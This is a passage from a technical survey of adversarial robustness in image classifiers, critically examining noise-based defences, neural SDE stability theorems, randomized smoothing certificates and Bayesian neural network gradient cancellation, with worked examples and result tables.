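The loss of a two-class linear model can have a steep slope but very little curvature. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the logit margin, positive when the model is right. At m = −10, where the model is confidently wrong, the slope is very nearly |w|, but the curvature is only about 0.000045 · |w|². The table gives values for |w| = 10 and σ = 0.2.

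| Logit margin | Slope of the loss | Trace of the Hessian | Second-order penalty | Exact rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0045 | 0.00009 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | 5 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| −10 | 10 | 0.0045 | 0.00009 | 0.0003 |

The Lipschitz constant of this loss is 10, so the formula of Liu and colleagues predicts a rise of 0.2 at every point. But the exact rise depends on the loss's curvature, so it is large at the boundary between the classes and almost zero at a margin of −10, where the loss is steepest.

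The penalty is just as small for a confidently correct input with a margin of 10 as it is for inputs that the model already gets wrong. A defender may have little reason to care about the wrong ones, but the correct input is still vulnerable. Its margin has a slope of 10, so an attacker can reach the boundary by moving the input a distance of 1.

### What survives of the claim

Curvature does limit slope if the bound on curvature holds everywhere. Suppose no eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the input exceeds β at any input. Then a step of length |∇ℓ|/β straight downhill lowers the loss by at least |∇ℓ|²/(2β). Since the loss can't fall below zero,

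|∇ℓ|² ≤ 2β · ℓ

A network with low curvature everywhere would be flat wherever its loss is low. Noise layers don't bound curvature everywhere, because they penalise it only around the training points.

The noise layers do provide the penalty derived for noise in hidden layers, which is an average of squared sensitivities at the training points, weighted by the network's uncertainty. In this architecture, the noise on the image is the more reliable source of that penalty. Batch normalisation follows each convolution and has a learned scale, so the network can reduce the relative effect of the fixed hidden noise by enlarging its activations, and the next normalisation layer then undoes the enlargement. The pixel values have a fixed range, so the network can't reduce the effect of the image noise in this way.

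Lim and colleagues come closer to a valid argument for recurrent networks. They prove that an input sequence's distance from the class boundary is at least the top class's lead in probability divided by a sum over time steps. Each term of that sum contains the largest norm that a product of the network's Jacobians reaches over the convex hull of the inputs (the set of all their weighted averages). The noise penalty contains similar products, but evaluated only on training sequences. The theorem therefore makes it plausible, but does not prove, that noise increases the distance to the boundary. Lim and colleagues also warn that shrinking these Jacobians too far causes vanishing gradients, which make the network harder to train.

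Xuanqing Liu's later work puts less weight on the Lipschitz explanation of noise. In the Adv-BNN paper, Liu and colleagues describe random components as a way to hide gradient information from attackers, and say that adding noise "blindly" to all layers is not the best use of randomness. The penalty on the input gradient in that paper comes from adversarial training. The Lipschitz argument was not the only explanation in the self-ensemble paper either, which also mentioned that noise at prediction time disturbs the attacker's gradients.

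### A network as a stochastic differential equation

A residual network adds a correction to its hidden state at every layer, h → h + f(h). If there are many layers and the corrections are small, the state changes almost continuously with depth t, and the differential equation dh = f(h, t) dt describes the change. Networks defined by such an equation are called neural ODEs (ordinary differential equations).

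Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural SDE*, add noise to this equation:

dh = f(h, t) dt + G(h, t) dB

Here B is Brownian motion, whose change over a depth s is Gaussian with mean zero and variance s. The function f is the drift and G is the diffusion, which sets the strength of the noise. The paper covers three types of noise. G is a fixed σ for additive noise, σ times the state for multiplicative noise, and σ times the drift for noise that imitates dropout. The noise stays on at prediction time, and the network averages its outputs over several runs.

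To analyse an attack, they solve the equation twice with the same Brownian path, once from the hidden state of a clean image and once from a slightly different state. The difference ε between the two trajectories then follows its own equation, whose drift f_Δ and diffusion G_Δ are the differences in f and G between them.

Their stability theorem comes from a textbook by Xuerong Mao. It requires a function V(ε) that measures the size of the difference, and three conditions:

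- V is at least c₁ · ‖ε‖ᵖ.
- The average rate of change of V is at most c₂ · V.
- The noise moves V with a squared strength of at least c₃ · V².

The long-run growth rate of log ‖ε‖ is then at most (2c₂ − c₃)/(2p) with probability one. If this bound is negative, the difference shrinks exponentially in the long run.

For multiplicative noise, take V = ‖ε‖², so that p = 2, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of the drift. The conditions hold with c₂ = 2L + σ² and c₃ = 4σ², which gives a growth rate of at most

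L − σ²/2

The difference therefore shrinks whenever σ² > 2L. In this account the noise doesn't reduce L, so a network with a steeper drift needs more noise.

### Shrinking paths with a growing mean

The one-dimensional equation dX = aX dt + bX dW, where W is again Brownian motion, has an exact solution:

X_t = X₀ · exp((a − b²/2) · t + b · W_t)

With a = 1 and b = 2, the exponent is −t + 2W_t. Since W_t typically grows only like √t, the −t term eventually dominates and almost every path shrinks to zero. Without noise, X would grow as e^t.

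Multiplicative noise shrinks typical paths because gains and losses of the same percentage don't cancel. For example, a 50 per cent rise followed by a 50 per cent fall leaves 75 per cent of the starting value. The noise doesn't change the mean of X_t, which remains X₀ · e^t, because equally likely factors of 1.5 and 0.5 average to 1. At t = 5, the median path has shrunk to 0.7 per cent of its starting value, while the mean has grown 148-fold because of a few enormous paths.

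(Liu and colleagues use the same example with a = 1 but print the exponent as 1 − σ² instead of 1 − σ²/2. They therefore say that σ > 1 is enough for stability, when the threshold is √2, as their own theorem implies. Their simulation used σ = 2.8, which is above both.)

A growing mean matters because the network classifies from an average over draws. If the drift and the classifier applied to the final state are both linear, the average difference in the class scores is the same as without noise, so the noise makes a typical run less sensitive but not the averaged prediction. This equality does not hold in general for a nonlinear drift, but the noise term still has mean zero and can affect the average difference only indirectly, by changing the states at which the drift is evaluated.

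The theorem also concerns the limit of infinite depth. In the example, at t = 1, the difference is still larger than at the start in 31 per cent of draws.

A more basic difficulty is that the result holds for starting differences of any size. If a small perturbation of a cat image shrinks towards zero, so does the difference between a cat and a dog. Shrinking both does not make the classifier more robust, just as a smaller Lipschitz constant does not help if the margin falls in proportion. Liu and colleagues accept that very large noise would remove all useful features, and so doubt that real networks can use as much noise as the toy example.

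### Additive noise cancels

With additive noise, the equation becomes dX = aX dt + b dW. Two trajectories with the same Brownian path receive the same noise at every moment, so it cancels in their difference D, which follows dD = aD dt. D therefore grows as e^(at), whatever the value of b.

With a nonlinear drift, additive noise can still move both trajectories into regions where the drift is steeper or shallower. But G_Δ is zero, so the theorem's third condition holds only with c₃ = 0. The bound on the growth rate is then L, the same as without noise, so the theorem shows no benefit from additive noise.

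Liu and colleagues offer their analysis as an explanation of earlier results with noisy hidden layers, including those of random self-ensemble. But random self-ensemble adds noise that does not depend on the activations, and the theorem explains nothing in that case.

The dropout-like noise must be very strong to stabilise the difference. Dropout that keeps each unit with probability p corresponds to σ² = (1 − p)/p. For a drift of aX, the growth rate is a − σ²a²/2. With a = 1, this is negative only if σ² > 2, which requires dropping more than two thirds of the units.

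Even for multiplicative noise, the result covers only a single Brownian motion that scales the whole hidden vector by one random factor. The general model allows separate noise on each coordinate. With n coordinates, the same choice of V then gives a bound of L + σ²/2 − σ²/n, which exceeds the noiseless bound when n > 2. This does not prove that such noise is harmful, since a different V might give a better bound, but the published condition σ² > 2L no longer guarantees stability.

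### The experiments with neural SDEs

Liu and colleagues trained neural ODEs and neural SDEs on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Noise improved accuracy on clean test images in every comparison. On CIFAR-10, it also improved accuracy on images with ten or more kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, at five levels of severity. The figures are percentage accuracies for the dropout-like noise.

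| Network | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 81.6 | 75.9 | 70.6 | 66.5 | 60.9 | 53.0 |
| Noise in training only | 83.6 | 77.0 | 71.6 | 67.2 | 61.6 | 53.8 |
| Noise in training and prediction | 84.6 | 79.1 | 74.0 | 69.7 | 64.2 | 56.0 |

The fully noisy network is about three points more accurate than the network without noise, both on clean images and at every level of corruption. Since corruption lowers the accuracy of both networks by about the same amount, the noise seems to improve generalisation rather than stability. On Tiny-ImageNet, the noisy network led by 0.8 points at the mildest level of corruption and did slightly worse than the network without noise at the two most severe levels.

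Under a multi-step PGD attack, the networks with multiplicative and dropout-like noise kept higher accuracy than the neural ODE on all three data sets, and dropout-like noise did best. Unfortunately, Liu and colleagues did not include additive noise, which would have given the sharpest test. If it had protected the network as well as multiplicative noise did, the stability theorem could not have been the explanation. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the additive and multiplicative kinds of noise gave almost the same accuracy (83.9 and 83.8 per cent). Liu and colleagues also do not mention averaging the attack's gradients over noise draws, so noisy gradients that misdirected the attack could account for some of the gain.

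Liu and colleagues also followed an adversarial perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image through the layers. The difference between the clean and attacked hidden states grew much more slowly in the network with dropout-like noise. This agrees with the theorem, but the two networks also had different weights, and training with noise might have produced weights that amplify perturbations less. Liu and colleagues measured the absolute size of the difference, not its size relative to the distance between classes.

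*How Does Noise Help Robustness?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) is a later version of the work, and its abstract still presents the theory as explaining the improved robustness.

### Recurrent and spiking networks

Lim and colleagues prove a similar theorem for recurrent networks. If the noise acting on the difference ε between two trajectories always has size σ · ‖ε‖, their upper bound on the growth rate is σ²/2 lower than it would be without noise. Their stated condition restricts the size of the noise but not its direction, which isn't enough to guarantee this reduction. Noise that always pushes at right angles to ε makes ε longer, by Pythagoras' theorem, so it raises the growth rate by σ²/2 instead of lowering it. Mao's conditions exclude this case because they require the noise to have a first-order effect on V, and a perpendicular push has none when V = ‖ε‖².

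Their trained network runs without noise, so the theorem could at most describe what happens during training, and their attack results are more informative about the weights. The task was to classify MNIST digits from a sequence of 784 pixels, and the attack was the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.1. The deterministic version of their network kept 58.9 per cent accuracy. Training with multiplicative noise of 0.02 and additive noise of 0.02 raised this to 79.6 per cent, and additive noise of 0.05 raised it to 86.8 per cent. Clean accuracy stayed at about 99 per cent throughout.

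No noise was present to misdirect the attack or to average over, so the training noise must have changed the weights in a way that helped. But the attack takes only one step, and a multi-step attack might have narrowed the difference.

Ma, Yan and Tang (2023), in *Exploiting Noise as a Resource for Computation and Learning*, apply the stability argument to spiking networks. Each unit has an internal potential that leaks away over time, and the unit spikes when the potential crosses a threshold. Ma and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the potential, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in most experiments, and conclude that the noise makes the network correct small errors faster.

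The theorem of Ma and colleagues doesn't apply to their own network, so it doesn't support their claim of an extra decay rate of σ²/2. At each time step, a unit's potential halves before new input and additive noise arrive. If two copies of a unit receive the same input and the same noise, the difference between their potentials therefore halves at every step, exactly as it would without noise. The theorem requires the noise terms of the two copies to differ by at least σ · ‖ε‖, but for additive noise that difference is zero.

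In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the noisy networks were consistently more accurate than deterministic ones under two attacks, the fast gradient sign method and a 30-step optimisation with a Euclidean budget. Neither attack, as they define it, averages over the noise. They also flipped spikes at random inside networks trained on event-camera recordings. The noisy network was more accurate by 4.5 points at a flip probability of 0.01 and by 46.3 points at 0.04. Random flips resemble the disturbances used in its training, so this result is little evidence of robustness to attacks.

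The analysis leaves out the threshold, where noise clearly smooths the response. Without noise, a tiny change in the potential can switch a spike on or off, whereas Gaussian noise makes the probability of a spike rise gradually, with a slope of at most 1/(σ · √(2π)), or about 1.3 per unit of potential when σ = 0.3. Any single run still either produces the spike or doesn't, so only the average over many draws is smooth.

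## Averaging over noise at prediction time

Averaging over Gaussian noise smooths a threshold, and it also smooths a whole network if the noise is added to the network's input. The Lipschitz constant of the averaged class probabilities then has a provable upper bound that depends only on the strength of the noise, not on the network's architecture or weights. This bound holds without any penalty during training.

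### The slope of an averaged score

Let h be any function of the input with values between 0 and 1. It could be the probability that a network assigns to one class, or a vote that equals 1 when the network chooses that class and 0 otherwise. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input coordinate and take the average:

ĥ(x) = E[h(x + σZ)]

Here Z is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. Even if h jumps, ĥ has a gradient everywhere, because moving x only shifts the Gaussian weights used in the average. Differentiating those weights gives the slope of ĥ in the direction of any unit vector u:

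u · ∇ĥ(x) = (1/σ) · E[h(x + σZ) · (u·Z)]

The derivatives of h don't appear in this formula, so it doesn't matter how steep the network is. The number u·Z is a standard Gaussian, positive half the time. The right-hand side is largest if h is 1 whenever u·Z is positive and 0 whenever it is negative. The expectation is then the mean of the positive part of a standard Gaussian, which is 1/√(2π). Hence

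slope of ĥ ≤ 1/(σ · √(2π)) ≈ 0.4/σ

With σ = 0.5 the limit is 0.80, even for a network whose own Lipschitz constant is in the millions. A step function reaches the limit exactly at its jump, so the constant can't be improved. (Salman, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, print a constant twice as large, because their proof replaces u·Z with its absolute value.)

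### From the slope to a certified radius

Suppose there are two classes, σ is 0.5, and the network assigns 90 per cent of the noisy copies of an image to the correct class. The smoothed classifier chooses the class with the most votes, so an attacker has to lower ĥ from 0.9 to 0.5. Because the slope of ĥ is at most 0.80, this takes a perturbation of length at least 0.4/0.80 = 0.50.

That estimate is too cautious, because ĥ can have a slope of 0.4/σ only where it equals ½. If 90 per cent of the noisy copies vote for the class, the votes can't all lie on one half of the noise. The steepest arrangement puts them in a region with a flat boundary that contains 90 per cent of the noise. In general, when ĥ(x) = p, the slope is at most

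φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / σ

Here φ is the standard Gaussian density, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard Gaussian falls with probability p. For p = 0.9, this value is 1.28, and the slope limit drops from 0.80 to 0.35.

The derivative of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), which cancels the numerator. The transformed score Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Salman and colleagues proved this result, as did Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*. Since Φ⁻¹(½) = 0, the attacker now has to move the image by at least

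σ · Φ⁻¹(p) = 0.5 · 1.28 = 0.64

The two estimates diverge as the vote becomes more one-sided. The table gives the guaranteed distances for σ = 0.5.

| Share of votes for the top class | From the plain slope limit | From the transformed score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 0.63 | 1.55 |

With more than two classes, the attacker can lower the top class's score and raise a rival's at the same time. Each transformed score changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so the class can't change within

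R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two leading classes. This is the certified radius of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, who first proved it by a different route. It amounts to a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, with the constant known in advance.

### What averaging does to the boundary

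Cohen and colleagues also show that nobody can certify a larger radius from the class probabilities alone. The worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation.

For a linear classifier, averaging doesn't change any decision. The noise is symmetric around the input and the boundary is flat, so the majority vote always matches the prediction without noise, and the certified radius R is exactly the distance to the boundary. Averaging smooths the score and provides a proof of robustness, but it doesn't make the classifier more robust.

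Averaging does help when the boundary is irregular. Suppose a network is right everywhere except in a thin slab of input space, 0.02 wide, that starts 0.05 away from the image. An attacker needs to move the image only 0.05 to fool the network. With σ = 0.5, fewer than 2 per cent of the noisy copies land in the slab, so the certified radius is about 1.07. (The smoothed classifier is in fact never wrong here, because the slab can't win a majority anywhere.)

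Real networks seem closer to the slab than to the linear classifier. Cohen and colleagues attacked an undefended network with DeepFool, and it kept much less accuracy than smoothing guaranteed for the same architecture. But the smoothed classifier used a network trained with noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

### Why this is not regularisation

The proof does not depend on how the network was trained. It applies even to an untrained network with random weights, whose averaged scores are just as smooth but useless for classification. Unlike the effect of a regulariser, the bound of 0.4/σ no longer holds once the averaging stops.

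Training noise has a different purpose here. It helps the network classify the noisy copies. In high dimensions, the noise vector is almost never close to zero. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and σ = 0.5, its length is about 194, hundreds of times the radius of 0.64 in the example. Noisy images therefore hardly overlap with clean ones, and a network trained only on clean images may misclassify them. Cohen and colleagues train the base network with the same Gaussian noise that they use for prediction. This makes the vote more one-sided and so increases R, but it does not change the transformed score's limit of 1/σ.

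Salman and colleagues also improve the vote by training the base network on images designed to fool the smoothed classifier. This gives higher certified accuracy at every radius than ordinary adversarial training of the base network. Carlini and co-workers instead pass the noisy image through a denoiser and then a conventional classifier, so separate components handle the noise and recognise the object.

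Training noise may also regularise the base network, as the penalty it places on squared derivatives suggests. This regularisation strengthens the certificate only if it makes the vote more one-sided.

### Noise in later layers

The guarantee changes when the noise enters inside the network. Let g(x) be the activations at some layer, and add the noise there. The averaged score is then ĥ(g(x)), where h now stands for the remaining layers. Its slope with respect to the activations is at most 0.4/σ, but its slope with respect to the input can be as large as

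L_g · 0.4/σ

where L_g is the Lipschitz constant of the layers before the noise. The layers after the noise make no difference. If L_g = 10, the radius of 0.64 shrinks to 0.064. A network can also make the guarantee worthless by enlarging its activations, just as it can escape the training penalty from hidden noise.

If noise is also added to the input, the input bound holds whatever happens in later layers, because the proof allows h to be random. The bound therefore applies to random self-ensemble, which adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the image, so its exact averaged probabilities have a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.4/0.2 = 2. But the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a Euclidean change of 1.74 on CIFAR-10. Certifying robustness to a change that large would require Φ⁻¹(p) = 8.7, meaning that the network misclassifies fewer than one noisy copy in 10¹⁷. The bound is far too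 weak to explain robustness at that budget.

### Pinot and colleagues on noise from the exponential family

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, extend the analysis of hidden noise to the exponential family, a broad class of distributions that includes the Gaussian and Laplace. They ask how much an attack can change the distribution of the network's random output. They measure this change with the Rényi divergence, a family of distances between distributions with a parameter λ, which becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence as λ approaches 1.

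Let Δ be the largest Euclidean change that an attack of the permitted size can cause in the activations just before the noise. For Gaussian noise of equal strength in every coordinate, the Rényi divergence between the clean and attacked outputs is at most

ε = λ · Δ² / (2σ²)

The proof has two steps. Before the remaining layers, the clean and attacked activations follow Gaussians with the same spread and with centres at most Δ apart, and the formula gives their divergence. The remaining layers then process both in the same way, and no such processing can make two distributions easier to tell apart. (This is the data processing inequality.)

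With Laplace noise, whose density is proportional to e^(−|z|/b), moving the centre by s changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(|s|/b). The divergence is therefore at most the sum of the absolute changes in the activations, divided by b. Gaussian noise needs a separate proof because the ratio of two shifted Gaussian densities has no upper limit.

From this, Pinot and colleagues bound the rise in error under attack. Let H(x) be the entropy of the predicted class, which is zero if every draw gives the same class and grows as the draws disagree. Then

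(error under attack) − (clean error) ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · E[e^(−H(x))]

Here "error" is the chance that a single random run is wrong, not the error of a majority vote. As before, the attacker doesn't know the draw in advance.

This bound is correct but loose. Take two classes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at every input, input noise of σ = 0.5 and an attack of length 0.2. With λ = 1, ε is 0.08 and the bound on the rise in error is 0.33. For an attack of length zero, the bound is still 0.28. The entropy term can be avoided, because the error can't rise by more than the total variation distance between the two output distributions, which a standard inequality limits to √(ε/2), or 0.2. For Gaussian noise, the transformed score gives a tighter limit, under which the probability of the correct class can fall from 0.90 to no lower than 0.81.

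### Their experiments

Pinot and colleagues trained a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10, adding noise to the images during both training and prediction. The attacker averaged over 80 draws of the noise at every step. The PGD attack took 20 steps with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 on pixel values from −1 to 1, which is slightly less than 8/255 on the usual 0 to 1 scale. The Carlini–Wagner attack took 30 steps. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

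| Network | No attack | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no noise | 87.3 | 45.6 | 46.8 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.32 | 87.6 | 56.6 | 51.2 |
| Laplace noise, 0.32 | 89.1 | 57.6 | 50.2 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.5 | 82.4 | 58.7 | 48.9 |
| Laplace noise, 0.5 | 84.6 | 58.9 | 47.9 |

There are good reasons to doubt these numbers, which would mean that noise without adversarial training beats adversarial training. The undefended network kept 38.4 per cent accuracy under the same PGD attack, whereas the network that Rakin and colleagues trained on clean images fell to zero after seven steps at a similar budget. The attack also hadn't converged, since accuracy with Gaussian noise of 0.32 fell from 72.0 per cent after 10 steps to 64.1 after 15 and 56.6 after 20. Pinot and colleagues themselves expect that averaging over many more draws would weaken their results.

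The theorem also does not explain the figures. The PGD budget allows a Euclidean change of 3.3 on the paper's scale. With σ = 0.5, this makes ε about 22 and the bound on the rise in error practically 1, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

Their ImageNet results fit the theory better. They compared a network trained with Gaussian noise of 0.1 to an adversarially trained one. The noisy network was more accurate under the Carlini–Wagner attack (30.1 against 10.0 per cent), which measures perturbations in Euclidean distance, but less accurate under ℓ∞ PGD (6.1 against 23.9 per cent). Gaussian noise protects mainly against Euclidean perturbations, and it should be weakest against ℓ∞ attacks when images are large.

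They also tried adding noise to the first layer's activations. On CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of 1.55 there gave 90.0 per cent clean accuracy and 52.6 per cent under PGD, while noise of only 0.2 on the image gave 91.3 and 53.9 per cent. The larger noise did not make the network more robust, as one would expect if only the noise relative to the first layer's sensitivity matters.

### Sampling and clean accuracy

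To certify an image, Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 new ones to calculate a lower confidence limit for its probability. They substitute this limit for p_A and assign all the remaining probability to one other class. If the limit is below ½, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it returns a radius that is wrong with probability at most 0.001.

Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius, because a finite sample can't prove that p_A is 1. At this confidence level, 100 votes that all agree certify a radius of 1.5σ, and 100,000 certify 3.8σ. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Predicting without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds for an ImageNet image with 100 copies, but with that many copies the procedure abstained on 12 per cent of images.

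More noise makes it possible to certify larger radii but destroys detail in the image. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 67 per cent at σ = 0.25 to 57 at σ = 0.5 and 44 at σ = 1. The best certified accuracy was 49 per cent at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, 37 at 1, 19 at 2 and 12 at 3.

### The maximum norm in high dimensions

As with any Euclidean certificate, a radius of R guarantees a radius of only R/√d in the ℓ∞ norm, where d is the number of coordinates. Cohen and colleagues' tightness result implies that the class probabilities alone can't justify a larger ℓ∞ radius, because a perturbation that changes every coordinate by the same amount can point in the worst direction.

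Salman and colleagues certified CIFAR-10 images against ℓ∞ changes of 2/255, which requires a Euclidean radius of 0.435. They improved on the best earlier certified accuracy by at least 3.9 percentage points. For the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels would need a Euclidean radius of 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, certifying that radius would require noise with a standard deviation σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range of a pixel.

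Changing the shape of the noise doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose the noise is independent across the d coordinates, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the attacker adds the same amount a to every coordinate. The average of the noise values has standard deviation σ/√d, so a base classifier can detect the attack by averaging the coordinates and change its answer when the average rises by more than a/2. By Chebyshev's inequality, once a reaches 6.3σ/√d, this classifier gives the original class on at least 90 per cent of noisy copies of the clean image and at most 10 per cent of noisy copies of the attacked one. Agreement among 90 per cent of the votes therefore isn't enough on its own to certify an ℓ∞ radius of 6.3σ/√d with any noise of this kind. For the ImageNet-sized image, certifying a radius of 8/255 from that agreement alone would require σ to exceed 1.9.

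However, higher resolution isn't always a disadvantage. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. If an image is enlarged by turning each pixel into a 4 × 4 block, averaging each block reduces the noise's standard deviation to a quarter. The classifier can therefore use four times as much noise and certify four times the Euclidean radius. The ℓ∞ radius stays the same because √d is also four times larger.

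### Smoothing a Lipschitz-constrained network

The worst case for averaging is a step, which a network with a small Lipschitz constant can't contain. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, use this to improve the slope limit. If h has constant L, its steepest possible rise from 0 to 1 is a ramp of width 1/L. The slope of the averaged ramp at its centre is L times the probability that the noise stays on the ramp, so

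slope of ĥ ≤ L · P(|σZ₁| ≤ 1/(2L))

where Z₁ is a standard Gaussian number. With L = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, the constraint alone and the averaging alone each give a limit of about 0.80. Together they give 0.63. This is the most favourable combination, and it increases the certificate by about 26 per cent.

A Lipschitz constraint also reduces the number of draws needed for a given precision, because the variance of h over the noise is at most σ²L². With L = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, the variance is at most 0.01, whereas a hard vote split evenly between two classes has a variance of 0.25.

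Delattre and colleagues tested the combined limit on a small CIFAR-10 network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 5. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent at several Euclidean radii. The two methods that average over noise use 10,000 draws.

| Method | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constraint alone | 40.0 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 9.2 |
| Averaging alone | 47.9 | 28.2 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
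| Both | 52.6 | 39.1 | 21.9 | 13.5 |

Combining averaging with the constraint is clearly better at every radius, but averaging took 0.9 seconds per image, compared with 0.004 seconds for the constraint alone. All three rows use the plain slope certificate, which understates the robustness from averaging when nearly all the votes go to one class.

They obtained much higher accuracies with a different improvement to Carlini's denoiser method, whose network has no built-in Lipschitz constraint. Their procedure adjusts how sharply the network's scores are converted into probabilities, and its confidence limits account for the observed variance. It certified 76.2 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25, 60.2 at 0.5 and 32.4 at 1. On ImageNet it certified 69.8 per cent at 0.5, 53.9 at 1 and 27.4 at 2. Cohen and colleagues had certified 49, 37 and 19 per cent at the same ImageNet radii. Most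 of the gain since then came from the denoiser and the stronger classifier, which had already reached 69.6, 51.6 and 25.5 per cent.

Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, investigate why smoothing certifies less robustness than attacks measure. Part of the gap is statistical. The two-class formula assigns all the remaining probability to one rival, so it certifies nothing when the top class has less than half the votes. The full formula uses the runner-up's own probability. If the top class has 40 per cent of the votes and no other class has more than 10, it certifies a radius of 0.26 for σ = 0.5. However, it requires confidence limits that hold for every class at once, which makes them loose when there are 1,000 classes. Delattre and colleagues therefore merge the unlikely classes into a few groups before computing the limits.

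Better confidence limits close only part of the gap. Delattre, Caillon and their co-authors attribute some of the rest to the standard certificate ignoring the base network's local Lipschitz constant, which tends to be small when the network is trained with noise. They derive a radius that includes this constant, but the radius is guaranteed only if the constant has a proven upper bound, which is hard to obtain for an ordinary deep network.

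## Random weights, cancelling gradients and explicit Lipschitz constraints

Gaussian noise on the input limits the slope of the averaged class probabilities, whatever the network's weights are, but Gaussian noise on the weights does not by itself limit it. With weight noise, the averaged prediction can be exactly as steep as the prediction without noise, and the individual networks drawn are on average at least as steep as the averaged prediction.

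### The slope of an average over weights

Take a linear layer with weight matrix W = M + G, where M contains the mean weights and G is Gaussian noise with mean zero. The average output for an input x is Mx, so the averaged prediction has Lipschitz constant ‖M‖, the spectral norm of M. This is the same as for a layer with weights fixed at M.

The spectral norm of a random draw is on average no smaller than that, because Jensen's inequality gives

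E‖W‖ ≥ ‖E[W]‖ = ‖M‖

For a single weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the mean absolute value is 1.17. The excess can be much larger in a large matrix. If G has 512 × 512 independent entries with a standard deviation of 0.05, its spectral norm is about 0.05 · 2√512 = 2.3. Since G and −G are equally likely, the expected norm of W = M + G is at least the expected norm of G, whatever M is. So if ‖M‖ = 1, the spectral norm of a sampled layer is on average more than twice that of the averaged layer.

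ReLU units can make the average steeper too. Suppose a unit computes max(0, wx), with w again drawn from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. For positive x, the unit outputs zero whenever w is negative, so its average output has a slope of 1.08 instead of 1.

As with noise on the input, random weights don't move the boundary of a linear classifier with two classes, because the score w·x is distributed symmetrically around its mean μ·x. The noise makes the probabilities less extreme but doesn't change which inputs are adversarial.

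### Why the gradients might cancel

These examples allow any mean weights, whereas Bayesian inference selects a particular distribution over the weights. It starts from a prior distribution and shifts probability towards weights that fit the training data, which gives the posterior distribution. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) presents a theorem that, in a certain limit, the input gradients of the networks in the posterior average to zero.

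A small example shows the idea. Suppose inputs have two coordinates, every data point has x₂ = 0, and the target equals x₁. Then every function

f(x) = x₁ + a · x₂

fits the data perfectly. If a = 5, an attacker can change the output a lot by changing x₂. But the data contain no information about a, so its posterior is the same as its prior. If the prior is symmetric around zero, a = 5 and a = −5 are equally likely, and the averaged prediction is x₁, which does not depend on x₂ at all.

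Carbone and colleagues apply this reasoning to images. They assume that images lie on a data manifold, a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than there are pixels. With unlimited data and width, a fully trained network has zero loss everywhere on the manifold. The loss is therefore constant along the manifold, so any remaining input gradient must be perpendicular to it. For each network with such a gradient v at some image, they construct another network that agrees with it on all the data but has gradient −v at that image. They argue that if the prior is uninformative, the two networks have the same posterior probability and their gradients cancel.

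Even if every network has an opposite, the average gradient need not be zero, because many weight settings might give the gradient v and only a few might give −v. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) describe the cancellation in the earlier work as a conjecture and prove it for infinitely wide networks whose data lie in a flat subspace.

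The proof uses the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network is a Gaussian process. Its mean prediction at x is a weighted sum of kernel values K(x, xᵢ) over the training images xᵢ. In a fully connected network, K depends on x only through the length of x and its inner product with xᵢ. If an attacker moves x at right angles to the subspace, the inner products stay the same and the length changes only to second order. The mean prediction therefore has zero slope in that direction, however few training images there are.

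The proof doesn't limit the slope within the subspace. Bortolussi and colleagues note that it also doesn't make the individual networks less steep, because the orthogonal gradient still varies from draw to draw. In the example with f(x) = x₁ + a · x₂, if a has a standard deviation of 5, its average over the network's 100 draws typically differs from zero by about 0.5. Real images also don't lie in a flat, low-dimensional subspace, although Bortolussi and colleagues expect approximate cancellation on curved manifolds when only nearby training images influence a prediction.

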